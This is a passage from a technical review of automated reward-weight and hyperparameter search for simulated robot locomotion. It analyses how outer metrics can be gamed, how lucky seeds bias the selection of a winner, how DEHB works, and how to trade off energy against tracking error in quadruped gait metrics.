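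where $z$ is the height of the torso in metres and $a_i$ is the command to motor $i$, at most 0.4 in size. Standing at 1.4 metres earns 28 points per step from the first term. Running all 17 motors at full strength costs only 0.27 points, and the impact penalty has a coefficient of 0.0000005. The constant 1 is the same for every policy, because an episode doesn't end when the robot falls. The standard return is therefore close to a measure of average torso height.

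It contains no separate penalty for falling, so a fall lowers the score by little more than the height lost until the robot is up again. In an invented example, a robot looping between standing and falling spends 60% of its time at 1.4 metres and 40% on the ground at 0.2 metres. Its average height is 0.92 metres, higher than the 0.75 metres of a steady crouch. The loop scores higher than the crouch as long as the robot stands for more than about 46% of the time.

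This is metric gaming by omission. The metric measures only part of the goal, so the search can raise the score by sacrificing the rest. A more accurate simulator would help if the controller were exploiting a motor delay missing from the simulation, but it wouldn't help here because the omission is in the metric.

However, a robot that stood up and stayed up would score higher than both policies under the standard return. The next table compares the three behaviours on several possible metrics, using the same invented numbers and ignoring the time needed to get up.

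| Metric | Stays standing | Loop | Crouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average height | 1.40 m | 0.92 m | 0.75 m |
| Greatest height | 1.40 m | 1.40 m | 0.75 m |
| Reaches 1.4 m at any time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest height in the second half | 1.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.75 m |

Every metric ranks staying up first or tied for first, but the metrics disagree on whether the loop is better than the crouch. This disagreement matters when a search finds no policy that does the whole task, as seems to have happened here, because the search then returns whichever failure scores best. Someone who wants a robot that can work on its feet would probably reject both the loop and the crouch.

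It is unclear how much the standard return favoured the loop. Faust and colleagues don't report how long the robot stayed up each time, and if Standup with SAC was one of the three exceptions, another policy had a higher standard return than the looping one. They also don't say whether "height" means the greatest, final or average height. If it means the greatest, the loop would have beaten the crouch on that metric too, and the height search didn't find it.

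Distance is also an incomplete metric. Faust and colleagues mention that a humanoid might run while flailing its arms, or roll along the ground. Both would get full credit for the distance covered.

### Why more searching can make this worse

Suppose 2% of weight settings produce a policy that exploits a gap in the metric and outscores every policy with the intended behaviour. A random search with 10 candidates has an 18% chance of including at least one such policy. The chance rises to 87% with 100 candidates and practically 100% with 1,000. The same metric could therefore look harmless in a small pilot search and fail in the full one.

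A surrogate model can make the search find policies that exploit gaps in the metric faster. Once one exploit has scored well, the model predicts good scores for similar weights, and the acquisition function proposes more of them. Testing each policy more often doesn't help, because extra runs correct for lucky scores, and an exploit's high score isn't luck.

Whether more searching eventually helps depends on which behaviour scores highest. In Standup, steady standing scores higher than the loop, so a stronger search might get past the loop and find steady standing. The distance metric doesn't penalize a humanoid for flailing its arms, so if flailing makes it slightly faster, a stronger search will favour flailing more reliably.

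### What a simple metric saves

Faust and colleagues argue that a simple metric reduces the work of designing a reward. Nobody has to choose the weights by hand, and the metric only has to rank finished policies.

People still have to do some of the work. They wrote the four reward terms beforehand, and the search only reweighted them. Someone also has to define the metric precisely, including whether to use the greatest height or the average. If complete success is too rare to guide the search, the metric must still give partial credit.

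Even established metrics can contain mistakes. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which covers a later version of these benchmarks, earlier code gave the bonus for being healthy even to unhealthy robots and always set a contact penalty to zero. The Standup documentation also says that some software versions reported all contact forces as zero. Faust and colleagues don't state which version they used. If it had this fault, the impact weights for Standup had no effect.

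Automation also removes a check, because someone tuning weights by hand watches each policy before changing the reward and would probably notice a loop early. An automated search may compare hundreds of policies by their scores before anyone watches a video. If the highest-scoring policy behaves badly, the designer has to change the metric.

A designer who changes the metric can rescore the trained policies if they are still available, as in the cross-evaluation. This avoids a new search only if one of them already behaves well. Otherwise, the designer needs up to 1,000 more training runs.

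An obvious fix for Standup is to subtract a penalty for each fall, but somebody has to decide how many centimetres of average height a fall is worth. Penalties for noise, effort or posture would each need their own weight, and the metric would gradually become another hand-weighted sum. Faust and colleagues leave searches with several separate objectives to future work.

The saving is probably largest for tasks like moving Ant as far as possible, where one number measures most of the goal. It is smaller when people also care about how the robot moves.

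### Newer searches that score well and look wrong

Most of the recent work uses language models to write reward functions as code. Several groups have also had people or AI models rate videos of the resulting behaviour, which makes omissions easier to detect.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems on four humanoid tasks. Eureka, from 2023, revises its rewards using numerical statistics. RDA, the paper's own system, uses an AI model that examines images of each policy and describes what went wrong. A different AI model then rated how closely the final behaviour followed the instructions. RDA succeeded 42% of the time and Eureka slightly more often, but RDA's behaviour was rated 0.70 and Eureka's only 0.47.

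In one task, the robot had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package instead. RDA also began badly but soon reached a success rate of 100%. Its rating was then only 0.30 because the robot leaned on the box with its torso. Later rounds raised the rating to 0.68, an improvement that the success rate could not have guided because it was already at its maximum.

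An AI model gave these ratings, and RDA's search also relies on an AI model's judgement, so some of RDA's lead may reflect preferences the two models share. The scale is also unclear, because the paper describes dividing ratings from 1 to 5 by five, which cannot give a result below 0.2, yet it reports 0.08 for a hand-written reward. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact ratings.

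*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the study with the nine high-scoring but unnatural humanoid policies, also compares people's ratings of task completion with the benchmark scores. The rank correlation was 0.78 for robot-arm tasks, 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid.

A low correlation can have causes other than a policy gaming the metric. On the care tasks, the raters gave higher marks than the benchmark (0.45 against 0.24 on average), partly because the videos often didn't show whether the tool touched the patient. The humanoid results look more like gaming, since the raters gave much lower marks than the benchmark (0.10 against 0.33) and 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The researchers expect the gap to widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback, but they haven't tested this.

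*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) found that human preferences did not match a measure of foot contacts on two Ant gaits. People preferred policies from ROOT, the paper's search method, to those from other methods overall. But the best competing policy had a higher contact score than ROOT's on both gaits, at 65% against 48% for a sideways crawl and 54% against 36% for a forward creep. The human comparison pools all the competitors, including some with contact scores near 1%, so people may not have preferred ROOT to the policy with the best contact score.

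The same study also shows that AI judges can overrate a policy. Three AI models gave one competing method's trotting policy an average rating of 3.94 out of 5, but it scored 0% on a measure that multiplies survival, speed tracking, leg coordination and smoothness.

Human feedback during the search can catch some of these problems. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a volunteer guided a search for a humanoid jump. The volunteer chose an early policy that seemed to attempt a jump with both legs but didn't get off the ground, and later rounds turned this into a more human-like jump. The researchers expected that a metric based only on leaving the ground would probably have selected a policy that merely lifted its legs. Of 20 people, 17 preferred the volunteer-guided jump to the best of 30 alternatives picked by an AI model. They compared only one pair of videos, so the result might not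 hold for other searches.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested more searches, for agents that drive in a racing game. All ten searches with human feedback produced a valid agent, but only three of the ten without it did, most likely because the other agents exceeded the limits on collisions and time off the track.

Replacing the person with an AI model may work least well near the end of a search. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the AI judge's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. But this comparison treats the benchmark scores as correct, even for any policies that gamed the benchmark.

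## Tuning reward weights together with learning settings

Faust and colleagues tuned reward weights and learning settings in separate searches on the simulated walkers. If the best weights depend on the learning settings, the weights they found are best only for the settings used during the weight search.

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tested for this dependence and then compared tuning the weights alone, the learning settings alone, and both together. They used four simulated tasks. In LunarLander, a probe has to land on a platform, and the outer metric is the landing time. In Ant and Humanoid, a robot has to walk as far as possible. In Wipe, a robot arm cleans a table with a sponge, and the metric is the amount of dirt it removes.

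### How the best weight moves

For LunarLander, Dierkes and colleagues mapped how one reward weight and one learning setting jointly affect the landing time. They tried 100 values of each and trained ten policies with PPO at every combination, or 100,000 training runs per pair. All other reward weights and learning settings stayed at their baseline values.

The three reward weights were for distance to the platform, velocity and tilting. The learning settings were the learning rate, the discount factor (how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones) and λ, which controls how much the learner relies on observed rewards rather than its own predictions.

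The best distance weight changed a lot with the learning settings, and the best velocity weight changed less. The region of successful training for the distance weight was not convex, so two good combinations of weight and learning setting can have a bad one between them. The best tilting weight was mostly near zero across learning settings, which suggests that this term hardly matters. Some reward weights gave poor results at every value of the learning setting.

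Dierkes and colleagues also used the same maps to look for the best learning setting at each reward weight. The best discount factor and λ changed a lot with the distance weight, but the best learning rate barely changed. On this task, one could probably choose the learning rate first and keep it, but the discount factor and the distance weight need tuning together.

The best distance weight may depend on the discount factor. Suppose landing earns a bonus of 100 and is 300 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.999, the baseline for PPO on this task, the bonus is worth 100 × 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74 at the start. With 0.99, the baseline for SAC, it is worth about 5, so the agent has little reason to land for the bonus and relies much more on the distance term to guide it.

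The maps cover one easy task and one algorithm, and each shows only two parameters. When Dierkes and colleagues later tuned all the parameters together, the best settings often lay partly outside the maps' good regions. They attribute this to changes in the other parameters.

### How DEHB searches

These larger searches used DEHB (Awad, Mallik and Hutter, 2021), which combines differential evolution to propose settings with Hyperband to set how long to train with each.

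Differential evolution keeps a population of settings. To make a new one, it picks three members at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. Suppose each setting consists of a distance weight and a velocity weight, and the picks are (4, 0.3), (7, 0.2) and (3, 0.6). Half the difference between the last two is (2, −0.2), so the new setting is (6, 0.1). The search then mixes it with an existing member, say (5, 0.4), taking each number from either one with equal probability. The result might be (6, 0.4). If it scores better than the existing member, it replaces that member. As the population gathers in a good region, the differences between members shrink, so the search takes smaller steps.

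Hyperband saves computation by starting with short trainings. Dierkes and colleagues used trainings of one ninth, one third, and the full length. A round might train nine settings at the shortest length, then the best three at the middle one, then the best one in full. Each stage takes as many steps as one full training, so the round takes as many steps as three full trainings, instead of the nine needed to train every setting in full. Other rounds start at the longer lengths, so that settings that learn slowly are less likely to be dropped early.

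DEHB promotes settings directly to longer runs only in the first round. In later rounds, it mutates the best settings from the short runs to make new settings for the longer runs. A new setting must beat an existing member of the population at the longer length to replace it. The full-length population can therefore keep improving even if the short runs are uninformative.

Unlike Bayesian optimization, DEHB has no surrogate model, so it needs almost no computation between trainings, and this overhead does not grow as the search goes on. Awad and colleagues ran 13,336 evaluations almost 100 times faster with DEHB than with BOHB, which does use a model, but each evaluation was only a table lookup, and this speedup hardly matters when a training takes hours. On a task closer to robotics, tuning seven PPO learning settings for cart-pole balancing, DEHB and BOHB performed about equally well, and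 both were roughly twice as fast as random search.

When scores are noisy, a setting that scores well by luck stays in DEHB's population until another setting beats it, and it can become a parent in the meantime. A Gaussian process compares a surprising score with the scores of similar settings and discounts part of it.

### When a short run misleads

Short training runs favour reward weights under which a policy learns quickly. In an invented example, a large bonus for staying upright gets a humanoid to stand early, and it shuffles 20 metres after a ninth of the training and 25 metres at the end. With a smaller bonus, it is still falling after a ninth of the training and covers 5 metres, but it runs 200 metres at the end. A search that continues only the best short runs would probably drop the smaller bonus.

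The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that good learning settings tend to learn quickly and bad ones fall behind early, so short runs should usually rank them well. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, found on two small control tasks that stopping weak runs early could hurt the search. Neither paper studies reward weights, where the danger may be greater because a weight changes which behaviour the policy learns as well as how fast it learns.

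An alternative to shortening the training is to make the task easier. Yang and Yin (2021) did this in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for Physics-based Character Animation*, using curriculum-based multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization (CMFBO). They tuned the body proportions of one simulated character and the learning settings of DeepMimic, a system that trains characters to imitate recorded human motion, but they did not tune reward weights.

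For the body proportions, an easy version of the task applied an outside force to help the character balance. For DeepMimic, it shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to as little as 1. The surrogate model takes the difficulty as an extra input, so results on easy tasks inform predictions for hard ones. The search begins with the easiest version and moves to a harder one once the surrogate is fairly certain about the score of the most promising setting. Training on the harder version starts from a policy already trained on an easier one.

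The body-proportion experiment is the clearest evidence that short training runs can be misleading. An existing multi-fidelity method that used short runs did worse than plain Bayesian optimization, which used only full runs. The same method did much better when it used easier tasks instead of short runs.

On DeepMimic, CMFBO tried 20 settings for walking and 23 for a backflip. Only 12% of the simulation steps for walking, and 25% for the backflip, went into the full task. The settings it found needed five to six times fewer steps to learn the motion than the published defaults. On a desktop computer, CMFBO found these settings within 8 hours for walking and 13 for the backflip, while a single training run with the defaults takes about 8 hours for walking and 16 for the backflip.

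Making the task easier could also favour reward weights that put too little value on balance, because a force that holds up the body can keep a robot upright when it would otherwise fall.

### Selection by luck

Even full training runs can mislead, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for lucky seeds as well as good weights. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this maximization bias. A simulator's random errors inflate the best score in the same way, but the bias from lucky seeds would exist even in a perfect simulator.

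Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, each trains once, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best observed score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Averaging each score over three seeds reduces the noise by a factor of √3 and the excess to about 1.4. With 1,000 candidates and one seed each, the excess would be about 3.2.

An inflated score leads to a worse choice only when a lucky candidate beats a better one, which can't happen if all the candidates are equal. The last column of the table therefore changes the example so that one of the 100 candidates has a true score 1 higher than the rest, where 1 is the standard deviation of the noise with one seed.

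| Seeds per candidate | Total trainings | Expected excess of the best score (100 equal candidates) | Chance that the better candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 73% |

With three seeds, the search picks the wrong candidate about three times in four, and every wrong choice is truly worse by 1.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search ends with a worse setting than one it had preferred earlier. They reanalysed published searches in supervised learning, where the noise comes mainly from limited test data. They excluded the 38.5% of searches in which tuning had barely helped. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no such loss, while in about 10% the final setting was worse on new data than the first one tried.

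Real candidates are rarely all equal. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared how much scores vary between learning settings and between seeds for policies that learn from fixed datasets. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, but among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about the same size. Even a noisy search can therefore rule out bad settings, but luck has much more influence on which of the good ones it returns.

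### Why the winner needs fresh seeds

The obvious remedy is to retrain with the winning weights on seeds the search has not used. The original score is biased in their favour because the search selected them for that score, but the new scores don't have this bias.

Eimer and colleagues show how large the correction can be by tuning PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing up. Each search had a budget equal to ten full training runs. The score is roughly the number of steps the swing takes, capped at 500, so lower is better.

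| Seeds per candidate | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

DEHB beats random search on the tuning seeds, whether one, three or five are used, but it is far worse on new seeds in every row.

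Independent luck on each tuning seed is very unlikely to explain the DEHB results. If a successful policy needs about 80 steps and a failed one 500, an average of 465 means only about one training run in twelve succeeded. Such settings would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding on all five tuning seeds, and the search tried far too few settings to make finding such a case likely. The search may have found settings that suit those particular seeds, which could happen if every candidate trains on the same ones. The tuning and test runs may also have differed in some other respect. In either case, the search score was useless as an estimate of later performance.

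Acrobot is an extreme case. Eimer and colleagues tuned on Ant, Humanoid and a third simulated walker with five seeds, then tested each winning configuration on ten new seeds. DEHB ranked first, while random search with a larger budget overfitted to the tuning seeds.

More seeds per candidate don't reliably solve the problem, since they leave less computation for trying other settings. Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three seeds generally worsened results on new seeds. Hertel and colleagues found no benefit from repeated trainings on their two tasks, and recommend Bayesian optimization with an acquisition function designed for noisy scores. However, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions varied more when settings were chosen with only three seeds than with 100. This comparison used 10,000 simulated experiments,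 in which settings were chosen on two of six tasks and then evaluated on all six with 250 seeds.

Re-evaluating the winner on fresh seeds gives an unbiased score, but it can't recover a better candidate that the search has already discarded. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that this two-stage approach throws away the first-stage results and ignores the uncertainty in the choice.

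Most of this evidence comes from varying learning settings. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) includes a dataset of more than 100,000 training runs, with ten seeds for each of 256 settings per combination of algorithm and task, but it doesn't vary reward weights either.

### Weights, learning settings or both

Dierkes and colleagues scored each candidate during a search by its average over three seeds. They repeated every search five times and trained each of the five winners with ten new seeds. They then took the median of each winner's ten results and reported the median of those five values.

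Each search had a budget equal to 133 full trainings with PPO or 80 with SAC. If this count leaves out the three seeds per candidate, the true figures are three times as high. Either way, the ten test trainings add little. The search over both groups had the same budget, although it had more numbers to tune: three to seven reward weights, depending on the task, plus seven learning settings for PPO or four for SAC.

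| Task and algorithm | Reward weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 |

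Tuning the reward weights and learning settings together was best, or statistically tied with the best, in every row except Ant with PPO. The largest gains were on Humanoid, where the untuned SAC policy scored only 3,273. On Ant, tuning the learning settings alone was enough.

The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because the researchers ran only five searches of each kind and removed up to nine of the 100 results in a comparison as outliers before the final test. The direction of the results is more convincing than the very small p-values. With PPO, tuning only the weights was the worst of the three approaches on every task, but with SAC it beat tuning only the learning settings on LunarLander and Humanoid. Tuning both seems sensible when it is unclear in advance which group matters more.

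It is less clear that the reward weights need a guided search. Another version used DEHB to tune the learning settings but gave each candidate random reward weights. With SAC, this version scored 5,913 on Humanoid, not significantly different from the full method's 6,033, and had the best median of all on LunarLander, at 171. PPO benefited more from the full method, which scored 234 on LunarLander and 5,433 on Humanoid, compared with 262 and 5,112 with random weights.

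For SAC on Ant and Humanoid, the search also tuned the overall scale of the reward, which affects how much SAC explores. Tuning the scale separately gave 8,199 on Ant, compared with 7,625 when the search could change it only through the individual weights.

The search used no robot time, but it took a lot of computation:

| Task | One search with PPO | One search with SAC | Hardware in use on average |
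|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 4 hours | 60 hours | 25 processor cores |
| Ant | 12 hours | 15 hours | 6 graphics cards |
| Humanoid | 36 hours | 60 hours | 6 graphics cards |
| Wipe | – | 120 hours | 32 processor cores |

Dierkes and colleagues also publish the single best settings for each task, with higher scores than those in the results table (6,583 instead of 6,033 for Humanoid with SAC). They picked these settings by their scores on the ten test seeds, so luck again affects the selection, and anyone who reuses the settings should expect a somewhat lower score.

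### What the metrics leave out

On Wipe, the standard training reward would have been a poor outer metric because a policy that leaves some dirt but keeps the sponge on the table until the end can collect more reward than one that cleans everything quickly. Policies from the combined search removed more dirt than those with only tuned learning settings, but scored lower under the standard reward (127 versus 134).

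The amount of dirt removed is a better metric, but it does not include how hard the arm presses. In the best published settings, the weight on removing dirt rose from 50 to 82.3, while the penalty weight for excessive force fell from 0.05 to 0.03. The force penalty's weight relative to the cleaning reward therefore fell to about a third of its earlier value. The paper doesn't report the forces, so it is unclear whether the arm pressed harder, which would be worth measuring on a real table.

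A policy could also shorten its landing time by crashing, and the paper doesn't explain how the metric counts a crash. But the SAC policies from the combined search scored about 287 under the standard reward, which penalizes crashes, so they probably landed properly.

### Subtracting the standard deviation

An average can also hide unreliable behaviour. Dierkes and colleagues ran a second set of searches in which the outer metric was the average score minus its standard deviation, both measured over many episodes of the same policy. (For landing time, where lower is better, the penalty has to be added instead.)

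On Humanoid with PPO, the combined search for the highest average produced policies that scored 5,433 and varied by 7% between episodes. With the penalty, they scored 5,485 and varied by 1%. Under the new metric, the first result scores about 5,050 and the second about 5,430, so the gap between them grows from 1% to more than 7%. On Ant with PPO, the penalty reduced the variation from 12% to 6%, while the average fell only slightly, from 8,049 to 7,923. The penalty did not help on Wipe, where the variation rose from 8% to 10% and the score fell from 136 to 130.

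The penalty measures the spread between episodes within each trained policy, so it makes a policy more consistent from one episode to the next. It does not directly penalize weights that work under one seed and fail under another. That would require subtracting the spread between seeds from the metric, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread.

The penalty can also favour a slower policy. Suppose one humanoid covers 6,000 units in 90% of episodes and falls immediately in the rest. Its average is 5,400 and its standard deviation is 1,800, so it scores 3,600. A slow walker that always covers 3,700 units scores higher. If a fall would damage a real robot, the slow walker is probably the better choice, but someone who mainly wants distance would lose almost a third of the average distance.

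## Quadruped gaits: combining tracking, energy and stability in one score

A four-legged robot has to match the commanded speed, stay upright and avoid wasting energy. In *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, Kim, Kim and Park (2023) combine all three in a single outer metric, the gait score. They used it to choose two reward weights for two simulated robots, the widely used ANYmal and a much heavier machine of their own design.

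The part of the training reward that they varied is

$$w_1\,e^{-(v_d-v)^2/4} \;-\; 10^{w_2}\,|\tau|$$

where $v_d$ is the commanded speed, $v$ the actual speed and $\tau$ the joint torque. The weights on the other terms, for turning and joint motion, stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues trained one policy with PPO at every point of a grid:

| | ANYmal | Heavy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's weight | 25 kg | 260 kg |
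| Tracking weight $w_1$ | 4 values from 2 to 12 | 4 values from 2 to 12 |
| Torque weight $10^{w_2}$ | 7 values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻² | 4 values from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻² |
| Policies trained at once | 28 | 16 |
| Simulated robots per policy | 146 | 256 |

ANYmal scored best with intermediate tracking and torque weights. Its score rose gradually towards these values on both rough ground and stairs, and the best regions for the two terrains overlapped, so one setting could serve both. The heavy robot's best regions also overlapped, but its scores dropped sharply next to the high-scoring region. With a tracking weight of 2, it learned to stand still at every torque weight.

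Kim and colleagues say the robot stood still because a heavy robot needs large torques to walk, so it incurs a smaller penalty by not walking. But the torque penalty can't be the whole reason, because the robot still didn't move at a torque weight of 10⁻²⁰, where that penalty is practically zero. One of the fixed penalties may have kept it in place, and the shape of the tracking term probably contributed.

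### The same tracking term in the reward and the score

The gait score combines torque, body tilt, change in body position and a tracking term, which is the same exponential as in the training reward. Some overlap is reasonable, since following the command is part of the goal. The score also leaves out the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the search can't raise it just by rescaling them. But any weakness in the shared term affects both the training and the score used to evaluate it.

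This term has a large weakness, which is that it rewards standing still. Perfect tracking gets 1, but a robot that stands still when told to walk at 2 metres per second gets 0.37. If the commands are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres per second in one direction, a robot that never moves averages 0.75. With a tracking weight of 2, perfect tracking therefore adds only 0.5 per step over standing still, which a modest penalty can cancel. With a weight of 12, it adds 3. The score has the same weakness, because its tracking part also gives the motionless robot three quarters of the maximum. Average speed error would have made the failure obvious, since it is 1.0 metres per second for the motionless robot and 0 for perfect tracking.

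The overlap between the reward and the score also favours the high-$w_1$ side of the grid. Raising $w_1$ trains the policy harder on a quantity that the score counts, so the score can go up even if the gait gets no steadier. One would have to look at tilt, torque and falls separately to tell whether the gait had become steadier.

The position term adds up the squared change in position from one time step to the next. It ignores the direction of movement, so a robot that rocks back and forth gets credit for every movement. Squaring also favours jerky motion, because moving 1 centimetre in each of two time steps adds 1 + 1 = 2, while moving 2 centimetres in one and pausing in the next adds 4. Nothing in the results suggests that the winning policies exploited either flaw, but a longer search might find policies that do.

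The scores come from the last training episode rather than a separate test, and each grid point had only one policy. But luck is unlikely to explain the ANYmal result, since neighbouring settings scored similarly and the pattern was alike on both terrains. In reply to the journal's reviewers, Kim and colleagues confirmed that they had tested only in simulation. They had also tried other reward terms but found that these affected the gait less.

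### Fourteen waves of experiments by an AI agent

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a search whose outer metric was velocity error, the average gap between commanded and actual velocity. This metric had a different formula from the reward. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, ran the search without a surrogate model. It read the training logs, changed the reward or the terrain, started new runs on four graphics cards and stopped runs that had frozen. People gave it only broad directions. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 waves on a simulated quadruped called DHAV1.

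The later waves mostly tuned weights:

| Settings | Velocity error | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking weights 7 and 3.5, gait weight 1.0 | 0.27 | 168.4 |
| Gait weight lowered to 0.5 | 0.271 | 156.3 |
| Height and tilt penalties also raised to −10 | 0.266 | 153.0 |
| Penalty on uneven foot timing also raised to −6 | 0.263 | 153.4 |
| Tracking weights also raised to 8 and 4 | 0.282 | 174.1 |

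The gait weight rewards the robot for moving diagonally opposite legs together. The agent tried seven values between 0 and 2.5, and 0.5 gave the lowest error. Strengthening the penalties on body height and tilt to as much as −10 reduced the error, but −12 made results worse.

In the last row, actual tracking got 7% worse. The total reward still rose, almost entirely because both tracking weights went up by a seventh. If the robot had moved exactly as before and tracking made up nearly all of the reward, the new weights would have raised the total from 153.4 to about 175, close to the observed 174.1.

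The small improvements are less certain. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best result was reproduced five times on three graphics cards, always with an error of 0.263. One rerun also matched the total reward of 153.4. Runs with different seeds would normally differ a little, so these runs probably shared a seed. They show that the software is repeatable but don't measure how much the error varies between seeds. The step from 0.266 to 0.263 could easily be smaller than that variation.

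The paper also reports inconsistent results for the tracking weights. It lists an error of 0.27 for weights of 7 and 3.5 in one place, but about 0.32 for such runs in another, which is worse than the 0.29 for weights of 5 and 2.5. The earlier run with the lower weights had trained for only half as long.

### What changing one weight at a time can miss

The agent usually changed one weight at a time, kept the changes that helped and then combined them. The values Khandelwal and Gupta list for the gait weight, stability penalties, tracking weights, foot timing and contact force make 7 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 1,008 combinations. The whole campaign had just over 70 experiments, many of which tested something else or froze. The agent therefore tried only a small fraction of the combinations, although Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that it searched the space thoroughly.

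This method can miss two changes that increase error separately but reduce it together. In a hypothetical example, the current setting has an error of 0.28. Lowering the gait weight alone raises it to 0.30, and strengthening the tilt penalty alone raises it to 0.29, so the agent rejects both changes. Making them together would have lowered the error to 0.25, because a robot with more freedom in its gait needs a stronger tilt penalty to stay level.

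The campaign gives evidence of such interactions. In the seventh wave, height and tilt penalties of −10, together with a strong contact penalty, produced policies that fell in every episode. Four waves later, the same height and tilt penalties were part of the best setting so far. By then the agent had raised the tracking and gait rewards and weakened the contact penalty. If it had ruled out −10 for good after the first failure, it would have missed the improvement.

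Bayesian optimization varies all the weights at once, so it could test such combinations directly, though with five or more weights and 70 runs it might miss them too. A search over weights can't diagnose a freezing simulator, but the agent found that boxes and stairs in the terrain were probably the cause. It then removed them, so the final error of 0.263 doesn't measure performance on stairs.

Velocity error also leaves out how much energy the robot uses. Survival alone would have been an even worse metric, because another type of policy in the campaign reached the end of most episodes by standing still, with a velocity error above 1.4.

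### Three ways to measure energy

Many training rewards penalize squared torque, because the heat produced in an electric motor grows roughly with the square of its torque. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed. A joint holding 20 newton-metres has a squared torque of 400 whether or not it moves, but its mechanical power is zero when it is still and 100 watts when it turns at 5 radians per second. A search that minimizes squared torque may therefore lead to straight legs and fast joints, while one that minimizes mechanical power may allow a deep crouch that heats the motors.

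How energy is calculated also matters. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds up the absolute power of all joints, on the grounds that a motor doesn't recharge the battery when it brakes. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) estimates the Unitree Go1's battery use by adding mechanical power, a heating term based on squared torque and a constant 42 watts.

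Cost of transport is energy divided by distance, and many papers also divide by the robot's weight. It is the only one of these measures that a robot can't minimize by standing still, since it would use energy without covering any distance. But it doesn't measure whether the robot follows its command. With a constant draw of 42 watts, the electronics alone use 420 joules per metre at 0.1 metres per second and 42 at 1 metre per second, so a robot told to walk slowly could improve its score by walking faster.

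Liang and colleagues found that the robot tended to stay in place when the energy penalty in the training reward was too large, and walked in a wasteful and unnatural way when the penalty was too small. The range of usable weights also changed with speed. For a simulated ANYmal, an energy weight of 3.0 gave acceptable tracking at 1 metre per second, but at 2 metres per second the weight had to be about 0.9. To map this relationship, they trained 176 policies, 11 at each of 16 speeds, though they note that a few speeds are enough in practice.

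Difficult ground creates a similar conflict. In *LoComposition* (2026), a larger weight on mechanical power lowered a quadruped's cost of transport, but also made it less likely to use the energy needed to cross the hardest terrain. The robot learned to walk at every weight tested, but the weight determined the balance between efficiency and the ability to cross difficult ground.

### An exchange rate between energy and error

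Since neither velocity error nor energy is enough alone, an obvious outer metric adds them. Somebody then has to decide how much error a joule is worth. Suppose a search has produced two policies:

| Candidate | Velocity error | Energy per metre | Score if 100 J/m counts as 0.05 m/s | Score if 100 J/m counts as 0.20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 m/s | 300 J | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 m/s | 200 J | 0.30 | 0.60 |

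Lower is better, so A has the better score in the fourth column and B in the fifth. They tie when 100 joules per metre counts the same as 0.10 metres per second. Searching cannot settle which is better, because that depends on whether the robot has to keep pace with a person or inspect a pipeline on one battery charge.

The weights are thus chosen in the outer metric instead of the training reward, which is easier. A weight in the metric only has to express a preference between measured results, like the performance weights in the Apollo experiment, whereas a reward weight also affects whether the robot learns to walk at all. Kim and colleagues' gait score also weights its terms, although its formula shows no coefficients. The choice of units partly sets these weights. For example, measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would multiply one part of the score by 10,000.

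A limit on one metric can replace the exchange rate between metrics. Liang and colleagues chose the largest energy weight that kept the tracking error below a threshold, and *LoComposition* uses the strongest energy penalty tested that still let the robot cross difficult terrain. A limit in metres per second is easier to explain than an exchange rate, but researchers still have to choose its value.

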